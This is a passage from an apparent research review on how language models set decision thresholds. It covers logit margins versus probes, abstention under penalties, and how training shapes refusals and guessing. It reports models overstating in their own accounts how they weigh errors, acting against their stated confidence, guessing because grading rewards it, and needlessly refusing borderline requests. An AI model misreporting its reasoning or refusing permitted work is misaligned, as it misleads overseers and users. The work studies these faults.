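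When the researchers negated the question, making NO the right answer for valid conclusions, the model still mostly answered YES and its accuracy fell to 38%. This suggests that the offset is mainly a preference for the word YES. Dong and colleagues found the opposite preference, for "No", and separated it from real reluctance by reversing their questions.

### Moving the cut-off

If the only fault is a misplaced cut-off, moving it should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off to the margins from 29 of the 30 types of argument, tested it on the remaining type, and repeated this for each type. The fitted cut-off was 2.93 instead of zero, so the model would answer YES only when that answer's probability exceeded about 95%. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The margin's d′ was 1.72, which limits any cut-off to about 81% accuracy if valid and invalid conclusions are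 equally common and their margins follow bell curves of equal width.

Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked just as well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid, not which ones. In a clinic, the equivalent would be knowing the share of patients with an emergency. Both methods aim for accuracy, so a task where one kind of error is worse than the other would need a different cut-off on the same margins.

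Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to about 82%. They mainly recentred the model's answers rather than teaching it how to do the task, since the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 while the AUC hardly changed (0.88 before and 0.89 after). They also changed the ranking of the margins somewhat, as the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79 rather than 1. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%. No cut-off on the original margins could have achieved this, so the reasoning must have improved the judgement itself.

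The researchers then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (Spearman rank correlation −0.93). When the margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models did no better than guessing.

Some correlation is inevitable, because a large enough offset forces the same answer every time. The ranking stayed fairly stable, which is more informative. Within each model, AUC varied two to eight times less across prompts than accuracy did. Refitting the cut-off for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

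A cut-off fitted for one wording worked only partly for others. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two wordings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. A developer who rewrites a prompt therefore needs to measure the threshold again.

### Telling a misplaced threshold from missing knowledge

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than guesses. Comparing the margin with a probe tells them apart:

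| Cause | Logit margin | Probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Ranks cases well | Ranks cases well | Move the cut-off |
| Misaligned readout | Near chance | Ranks cases well | Change how the hidden state determines the scores |
| No detectable knowledge | Near chance | Near chance | Improve the judgement itself |

A maze task tested the third case. The prompt lists an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and gives a proposed final position. Each false position is the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone does not show whether it is correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost no information about the answer to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the hidden state contained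 some information about the answer, but much of it did not reach the margin.

The experiments also produced a failure that moving the cut-off cannot fix. In 30 further configurations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not. With one order of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every invalid conclusion above the valid ones. The model had distinguished the two groups but attached the wrong letters to them. Moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%, because a new cut-off cannot reverse the order of the cases, as Laubrock also notes.

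Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a process that may explain these reversals. They trained probes on two models that answered multiple-choice questions. Right after the last option, the probes could detect which option the model would choose, but could detect its letter only close to the answer. When they shuffled the letters and kept the options in place, the early signal still followed the option. A model that chooses an option before finding its letter can make the right choice and still give the wrong letter.

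### What changes in larger models

The misplaced threshold largely disappears in bigger models of the same family:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUC of logit margin | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Margins on the YES side | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy, higher-scoring of the two words | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
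| Accuracy, model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

By 4 billion parameters, zero is nearly the right cut-off, so fitting a new one gains almost nothing. The 8-billion model does worse than the 4-billion one when it writes freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and these counted as errors. Its accuracy on the remaining replies was 93.7%.

The pure form of the failure, in which one number obscures an otherwise good judgement, was seen in a very small model answering artificial yes/no questions in English. Villuri and colleagues nevertheless argue that much of the "hidden knowledge" reported in other work is present in the output scores, and that researchers should compare probes with the logit margin before concluding that a model has any.

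Some reported gaps come partly from how they were measured. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe's AUC of 0.98 with a model's hit rate of 45% on medical hazards, but an AUC covers every threshold and a hit rate only one. A better method of reading the model's replies also raised the hit rate to 73%. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

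Other results are harder to attribute to a threshold. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored possible answers to factual questions using the model's hidden state and, separately, its output probabilities. The hidden-state scores were better in all 12 set-ups, by an average of 14% for a Llama model and 57% for a Gemma model. A misplaced threshold cannot explain this gap, because both methods produce scores rather than final answers.

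Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* that the gap depends on the task. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models' answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On most tests of factual knowledge, the difference was close to zero. On a test of social bias, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions because they do not contain enough information. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A constant preference against "undetermined" could produce this pattern, so a misplaced threshold may be part of the cause.

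Park and colleagues attribute the gap to a misaligned readout, because in later layers the directions that predict the correct answer are almost at right angles to those that predict the model's answer. But a large angle is weak evidence of lost information. In Qwen3-4B, Villuri and colleagues found that the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the best probe did, even though the direction that sets the margin was about 75° from the line connecting the two groups' average states.

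### Speech models lose more at the readout

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured both kinds of loss in the same models. Five models that accept audio listened to actors and chose between happy, sad, angry and neutral by answering A, B, C or D. The researchers compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the best linear rule they could fit to the four letters' scores, and with that of a probe on the full hidden state. They used two collections of recordings, which made ten combinations of model and collection. The first three rows below come from the collection called CREMA-D:

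| | Model's answer | Best rule on the four scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53% | 73% | 87% |
| Phi-4-MM | 28% | 35% | 72% |
| Average of all ten | 47% | 57% | 75% |

On average, a poor decision rule accounted for about 10 points of the 28-point gap between the answer and the probe, and information that did not reach the four scores accounted for the other 18. Most of Qwen2-Audio's gap came from the rule. Phi-4-MM was barely better than guessing, and no rule applied to its scores would have helped much.

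The fitted rule can rescale and combine the scores, so it does more than move a threshold. Peng and Nuchged also tried a simpler adjustment that can be made without knowing the correct answers. It lowers the scores of letters that a model favours on average and raises the others. This improved the answers in all ten combinations, by 1 to 14 points, and gave 27% to 87% of the gain from the fitted rule. It relies on the four emotions being about equally common, so it would be unsafe to apply unchanged where one answer is rarely correct.

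The loss at the readout is less certain, because the probe can draw on thousands of numbers and the fitted rule on only three differences between scores. Peng and Nuchged therefore tested whether the models use the extra information. They took two recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions, and copied part of the model's hidden state for one into its hidden state for the other. Copying the part that directly sets the letters' scores changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than copying random directions did. Copying the most informative directions outside that part never added more than about 2 points. The models may still use information spread over more directions than the four the researchers copied at a time.

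### Detecting an error without predicting failure

A probe can also detect something real that is of little use for the decision at hand. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. In all five set-ups, which used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe detected the planted error with an AUC above 0.98. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data, with an AUC above 0.91.

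The models' output gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers. When asked for a confidence score, they used only two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

However, the probe could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUC between 0.47 and 0.53). This estimate is rough because an error counted as harmful only if the model solved the problem without it, which happened less than a third of the time. When the researchers had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe's alarm rate fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve. A developer who used this probe to decide when to call a person would escalate nearly every chain with a planted error, including those that still reached the right answer.

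## Actions that contradict the model's stated belief

A model can state a probability and then choose an action that does not fit it. The model may change its probability when the prompt mentions the consequences of each action, even though the evidence is the same. Or it may keep its probability steady but weigh the consequences wrongly when it chooses.

Suppose a model, asked only for the risk, gives the student who passed none of nine courses an 85% chance of dropping out. If needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, offering support has an expected cost of 15 and withholding it has one of 850. If the costs are swapped, offering support has an expected cost of 150 and withholding it has one of 85, so the model should withhold support.

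Suppose the model offers support under the swapped costs. If it still reports 85%, it has misapplied the costs. If it now reports 95%, offering support has the lower expected cost (50 against 95), so the action fits the reported belief, but that belief has changed for no good reason. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error.

### The same evidence with different stakes

Yamin and colleagues, who wrote the dropout case, measured the two faults separately in six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and turned each case into a short description. They asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they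 gave the model the same description and a decision to make, and it reported a probability and an action in one reply.

Every case came with five pairs of costs, which put the threshold for acting anywhere from 9.1% to 90.9%, and with eight framings of the decision. The prompts never stated the threshold. These are four of the framings for the student, with the amounts that give a threshold of 9.1%:

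| Framing | Acting | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Pay 100 for full cover | Lose 1,100 if the student drops out |
| Bet | Win 1,000 if the student drops out, lose 100 otherwise | Win and lose nothing |
| Choice of fee | Receive 1,100 only if the student drops out | Receive 100 for certain |
| Relative costs | Costs 1 unit if the student stays | Costs 10 units if the student drops out |

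With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decisions for each model and style of prompt.

When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. A coin toss would contradict it half the time. The reply format put the probability first, so each model had already stated its number when it chose an action. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

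The models' stated probabilities also moved. A model gives slightly different answers each time it is asked, so Yamin and colleagues estimated this sampling noise and removed it. They subtracted squares because that is how independent errors add. For example, if beliefs moved by 0.20 on average and noise alone would move them by 0.08, the excess is √(0.20² − 0.08²), or about 0.18. The excess they found was 0.16 to 0.24. A risk that a model first put at 30% might come back as 10%, which is enough to reverse the decision if the threshold is 16.7%. The measure ignores direction, so it can't be used to tell whether models exaggerate a risk when missing it would have serious consequences.

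Reasoning mainly reduced the contradictions between belief and action. In another version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to think step by step, work out each choice's expected value and pick the better one. Contradictions fell to between 5% and 8% of decisions for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models. These models can evidently do the calculation, but they don't do it reliably when they have to answer immediately. The smaller models still contradicted themselves on 15% to 50% of decisions, even when the prompt included worked examples. Beliefs remained unsteady, with an excess of 0.10 to 0.27 across the prompts that asked for reasoning.

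### Deciding without knowing the costs

If a prompt leaves out one of the two costs, it doesn't determine a threshold, so a model that decides anyway must be getting its threshold from somewhere else. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models notice the omission. In half of the cases, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. For example, the student's case might mention that the intervention takes about 45 minutes but omit the cost of giving unneeded support. The model had to say which costs, if any, were missing, and decide only if it had both.

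The models gave the right diagnosis in 11% to 43% of cases when they answered immediately. A model that always claimed to have enough information would have scored 50%, so failing to spot missing costs cannot fully explain these scores. The model that scored 11% must also have been wrong about most of the complete cases. Reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%.

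The best models got both the diagnosis and any required decision right about 70% of the time with this help, and no model exceeded 30% without it. Outside a test, users usually don't say how harmful each kind of mistake would be. For example, a patient who describes chest pain to a chatbot does not add how bad a missed emergency would be compared with a wasted trip to hospital.

### Penalties and bets

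Larger commercial models make similar mistakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, a penalty stated in the prompt. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

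The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, so they did not have the first fault, but they kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, its choices matched the rule on only 19% of questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

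Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores as if each model had applied the correct threshold to its own stated confidence, to see how much of the loss came from the decision rule. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, so nearly all of its loss came from its decision rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from −0.78 to −0.46, because the model was often very confident in wrong answers. Even with the correct rule, none of the ten models scored above zero, the score for always abstaining, so errors in their stated confidence also contributed to the loss.

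Bets are a more direct test, because the right bet depends on whether the bettor's probability is above or below the market's. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) first had seven models bet on a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. All but one, a small Gemma model, always chose the right side. They then used real forecasting questions that opened after the models' training data ended. On these questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not.

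The models may have made some of these errors by betting on the outcome they considered more probable, whatever its price. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event, but a model making this mistake would bet on it. The coin test cannot detect this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more probable. The models saw the market price only when betting, so they could also have reasonably revised their beliefs after seeing it. That explanation is less likely because moving part of the way towards the price would make the bet smaller without reversing it.

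In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that guaranteed a correct answer. The prompt told them to search only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues checked only whether models searched more often when their confidence was lower, without assuming a particular threshold for "unsure". Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero.

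### Trade-offs that models misreport

Models' reports of how they weigh different errors are also a poor guide to their decisions. In the medical tasks that Yamin and colleagues used to infer these weights from decisions, all four models overstated how heavily they weigh a missed disease against a false diagnosis. If a model rates a missed disease as 10 times as bad as a false diagnosis but acts as if it were only 3 times as bad, a doctor relying on its report would expect it to diagnose the disease at any risk above 9%, when it actually waits until 25%.

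The researchers also asked the models about costs with a specific patient's details in the prompt, in case the general question was too abstract. With those details, the reported costs predicted more of Llama 4 Scout's decisions (60%, up from 55%) but fewer of DeepSeek-R1's (32%, down from 41%).

### Evidence that confidence does guide action

Other experiments find a closer connection between a model's confidence and its actions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They took the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer and rescaled it to match how often such answers were right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

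GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and more often when its earlier confidence was low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. This threshold would be right under a scoring rule like Wang and colleagues' if a wrong answer lost 3.3 times as much as a right one gained.

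The 77% threshold is specific to that prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The threshold was also gradual. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o still answered about a quarter of the questions at 57% confidence and abstained on about a quarter at 97%. Abstaining raised its accuracy only from 64% to 69%. The confidence measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90, so dropping the least confident 57% of answers should have raised accuracy to over 90%. Confidence predicted abstention better than any other predictor tested, but much of the decision depended on something else.

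Kumaran and colleagues tested for cause and effect with activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's hidden state while it runs. They derived the direction by comparing confident with unconfident answers in Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the hidden state towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it towards high confidence reduced this to 7%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

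The steering clearly changes behaviour, but this division is hard to interpret. Confidence was measured as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option, and the model abstains whenever that difference is negative. The supposed cause is therefore almost the same as the decision. A steering direction that made the model more likely to abstain, without changing its estimate that any answer was right, would also register as a change in confidence.

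The wording of the prompt also affected whether models abstained. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence, Gemma 3 27B mostly failed to follow the instruction until they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. They left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model may abstain more on the questions it is less confident about within one prompt, yet fail to move its threshold when the penalty for a wrong answer changes.

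Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attribute models' bad decisions to inaccurate beliefs about their chances of success. They offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Every model overestimated its chances, even after repeated failures. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given those estimates.

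That conclusion depends on what counts as rational. Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions they were judging, so a model that accepted contracts only when it put the chance of success above 70% could pass as rational but risk-averse, even though the stated payoffs imply a threshold of 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, although its average estimate of success stayed well above 50%. Its profits rose because a threshold that was too high for the payoffs compensated for estimates that were too optimistic. GPT-4.1 remained too optimistic, kept accepting contracts at a high rate, and made roughly no profit.

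### Whether the stated probability is the belief behind the action

All of these comparisons assume that a model acts on the probability it reports. If it does not, an apparent contradiction may be a sensible action based on a different belief. Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The methods of eliciting confidence may be poor, or the models may have no stable confidence to elicit. The bets offer some support for the first explanation. Each model mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed the goal it was to maximise, with a correlation of around 90%, so something consistent was driving the bets, even though it was not the reported probability.

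Across the experiments by Pal and colleagues, a model's calibration had an average correlation of only 0.17 with how well its actions followed its confidence. A developer could therefore make a model's stated probabilities more accurate without bringing its actions any closer to them.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its choices. Neither test requires knowing how the model weighs different errors. They applied both tests to the same four models and four medical tasks as in their work on revealed costs.

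The first test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model's choices reveal about the patient. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk each, but diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and not in the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the 60 are, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated 30% leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though mostly by a small amount. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

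The second test checks whether choices shift steadily towards treating the patient as ill when the stated risk rises. They clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were consistent with either a steady shift or no shift. In the remaining one, Llama on childhood fever, choices shifted away from treating the patient as ill when the risk rose.

A model that passed both tests would behave like some roughly rational decision-maker with the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that it might still not hold that belief, since a model that misreported skilfully could also pass. A model could also fail without having a second, hidden belief. If it rounds its probabilities or reports them with some random error, its choices may reveal information that the reported probabilities leave out.

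The stated probabilities also break the rules of probability. If 40% of patients have a symptom, and the risk of disease is 50% with it and 10% without it, the overall risk must be 26%. The models' answers to such questions were usually less consistent than those of a simple statistical model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that coherence comes in degrees. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for the idea of a belief to be useful.

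Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence captures part of what drives a model's decision. When they asked four models to rate their confidence in words, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities of the answers. The ratings and the probabilities were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). In Gemma 3 27B, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer could partly predict both measures, and neither measure explained much of the probe's ability to predict the other. A stated probability therefore seems to capture only part of the model's internal signal.

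Incomplete reporting of a model's beliefs cannot explain every contradiction. The models that Wang and colleagues tested answered nearly every question even when the penalty was 100 points, which would be justified only if their hidden confidence was above 99% each time, including on the many questions they got wrong. Incomplete reporting also doesn't obviously explain why asking for an explicit calculation removed most of the contradictions in the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

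When the decision prompt includes a model's own earlier estimate, the model defers less often and its choices become much more predictable. The costs that Yamin and colleagues fitted predicted 85% to 100% of decisions with the estimate in the prompt, compared with 61% to 82% without it. The models can thus apply a consistent rule to a number they are given, but they seem to rely on that rule less when they have to form the estimate themselves.

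Supplying a number changes more than the model's belief, though. When the researchers supplied the true probabilities instead, assuming that only the belief had changed did not let them predict which models and tasks would improve most (correlation −0.26). They predicted this much better when they also allowed for a change in the costs implied by the choices (correlation 0.75). A developer who adds a risk score to a prompt may therefore also move the model's threshold.

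## How training sets the threshold

When a model has no information about how bad each kind of mistake would be, its threshold must come from training, and developers rarely choose it. The threshold can result from how often each answer appears in the training text, examples of refusals, human raters' preferences, or how a reward scores mistakes.

### Answer frequencies

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard pretraining objective pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose the text describes many patients with the same complaint, and nurses referred 30% of them to hospital. A model that has learned this frequency gives "refer" a probability of 30%. If it always writes the more probable answer, it refers none of these patients, even though none of the nurses followed that policy and the developers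 didn't choose it.

The smallest Qwen model tested by Villuri and colleagues answered YES to every logic question, and its base model, the version before post-training, already did so almost every time. The base model's average margin was 2.6 standard deviations on the YES side, although the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.91. The base model with 4 billion parameters had almost no offset and was right 91.4% of the time.

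Preference training therefore did not create this bias, but Villuri and colleagues could not determine whether post-training made it worse. The post-trained small model had a larger offset, at 4.6 standard deviations, but it was tested with a different prompt format. With the base model's prompt, the post-trained model's AUC fell to 0.60, so the two versions are hard to compare. The researchers also did not identify which pretraining text produced the bias.

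### Examples of refusing

Developers teach models to refuse by showing them examples of refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested adding harmless requests to the training examples, paired with requests the model should refuse. The added pairs cut needless refusals of borderline requests by 48 percentage points in a Qwen model and 53 in an R1 model, while correct refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. Results on more general safety tests changed little, so the effect was mostly confined to requests like those in the pairs.

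Moving the threshold alone would rarely produce these figures. If the evidence for the two kinds of request forms bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold far enough to remove 48 points of needless refusals will usually remove many correct refusals too. That loss could be as small as 3 points only if the Qwen model still refused about 97% of the requests it should. Otherwise, the pairs must also have made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

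The wording of the training examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both together. Explanations alone led to the fewest false refusals, with either 256 or 2,048 training examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raised the share of safety examples containing such reasoning from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. As the share rose, false refusals by Llama-2-7B fell consistently, and the model did not become less safe.

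The order of training can also have a large effect. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught models to refuse harmful requests and decline questions they could not answer. Teaching the safety refusals first produced a model that refused many harmful requests but also gave far fewer correct answers to factual questions. The reverse order preserved the model's factual answers.

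### Judging who wrote a text

These experiments changed the training examples directly, whereas Laubrock compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their finished post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Many gave the same answer to nearly every text, so Laubrock calculated d′ from the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words.

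With the same prompt, d′ was 0.34 lower on average after post-training (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and type of text. For example, Gemma 3 12B's d′ on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. With three different prompts, the average fall was 0.29, but d′ fell with every prompt in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

The information needed for the judgement was easy to find. Probes on the hidden states and classifiers that only counted words both separated the textbook summaries almost perfectly. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most models, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

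Some developers had released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of post-training. In the two models Laubrock examined most closely, OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, the d′ of OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and ended at −0.44. For Apertus it fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. Later stages usually added little, although one version of OLMo 3 declined on the chats only during preference training.

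Laubrock combined layers from different checkpoints to find out where the change took effect. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ rose to 0.59. The reverse combination lowered it to −0.50, below the fine-tuned model's score. Swapping the hidden states at the text's positions halfway through the network made no difference to the judgement, but swapping those at the question and answer cue that followed the text changed it. Fine-tuning had changed how these models used the text when answering the question.

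### Stated base rates

Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to being told how common AI texts were. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the log-odds that any given text is by an AI should rise by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models moved only 6% to 51% as far as they should have. After post-training, five of the six moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as they should have. If the text itself gives no clue, for example, a model's probability should rise from 20% to 80%. A model that moves half as far as it should would go from 33% to 67%, and one that moves twice as far would go from 6% to 94%.

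A sentence about how common emergencies are could therefore move a post-trained model's decisions much further than it should. But the size of the effect depends on the wording. Naming the share of human texts first reduced the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61. Post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general, so part of the overreaction may not be specific to base rates.

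### Why below-chance answers are not a threshold fault

After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it tended to score the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. No threshold can cause this, because a general bias toward answering "human" lowers every text's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

Moving the cut-off would not help, as with the models that attached the wrong letters to their answers. If the model's scores for AI and human texts formed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between the peaks would label 31% of AI texts and 69% of human texts as AI. A more lenient cut-off that correctly labelled 84% of the AI texts would also mislabel 98% of the human ones.

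### The opposite result for negated statements

Laubrock found that post-training repaired a different judgement, whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false perfectly in all six base models, but some answered badly. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.80, and those of the Apertus base model were below chance at −0.88. Both models answered "False" almost every time.

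After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 reached 3.36 and Apertus reached 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. Fine-tuning therefore corrected the ordering of the answers in Apertus, which a change of threshold could not have done. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements perfectly. Post-training left Qwen3 unchanged and made OLMo 3 somewhat worse.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the two tasks changed in opposite directions. Laubrock searched all 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning set and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation. Mathematics or reasoning examples could also have taught the models to handle negation, and a keyword search can miss requests with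 unusual wording.

### Two thousand added labels

Laubrock tested the role of the data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgements of who had written a news text. The table gives the average d′ over three runs for each version, with the official fine-tuned model for comparison:

| Texts judged | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels | Official fine-tuning |
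|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Training on news texts with correct labels made the models much better at recognising AI writing in news and textbooks, but reversed their judgements of chats. Training them to judge the topic of the same news texts did not have these effects. The features that mark AI writing in news are signs of human writing in chats. A probe trained on the base model to recognise AI-written news also ranked the chats in the wrong order. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

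Chance in the training process can set the threshold when the examples do not determine where it should be. Random labels gave the model no useful rule, but it still learned to answer the question. Across the three runs, its criterion for answering "AI" ranged from −1.10, a strong readiness to give that answer, to +2.33, an extreme reluctance.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

After imitation, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model that is right with probability q can expect

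q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only if q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. Kalai and colleagues use this result to propose tests that state the threshold t in their instructions.

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model with 60% confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer has no penalty and the expected score is +0.6, so the model should guess. It should guess even at 1% confidence, because the expected score is still above zero.

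This is the general cost rule with a cost ratio of t/(1 − t). Right-or-wrong grading sets that ratio to zero, so a model never scores better by handing a question to someone else than by answering it.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading, and they conclude that optimising for these benchmarks produces models that guess. Their mathematics shows which behaviour earns the most points, but they did not train models to test whether benchmarks have this effect in practice.

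Right-or-wrong grading affects the threshold more directly when it is used as the training reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such rewards often make calibration worse and increase wrong answers in other subjects. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. Adding such problems to the training, with a reward for declining them, restored the models' tendency to decline.

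### What raters reward

Preference training uses human judgements instead of an exact score. The review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn this preference.

Undetected errors would have a similar effect. Suppose raters give 1 point for an answer that looks right, 0 for "I don't know", and −3 for an error they notice. If they noticed every error, answering would score higher on average than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence was above 75%. If they noticed only half, a wrong answer would earn −1 on average, and the threshold would fall to 50%. Preference data could plausibly lower a model's threshold for answering in this way, but the review does not test this by changing the raters' preferences and measuring the result.

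### Changing the penalty

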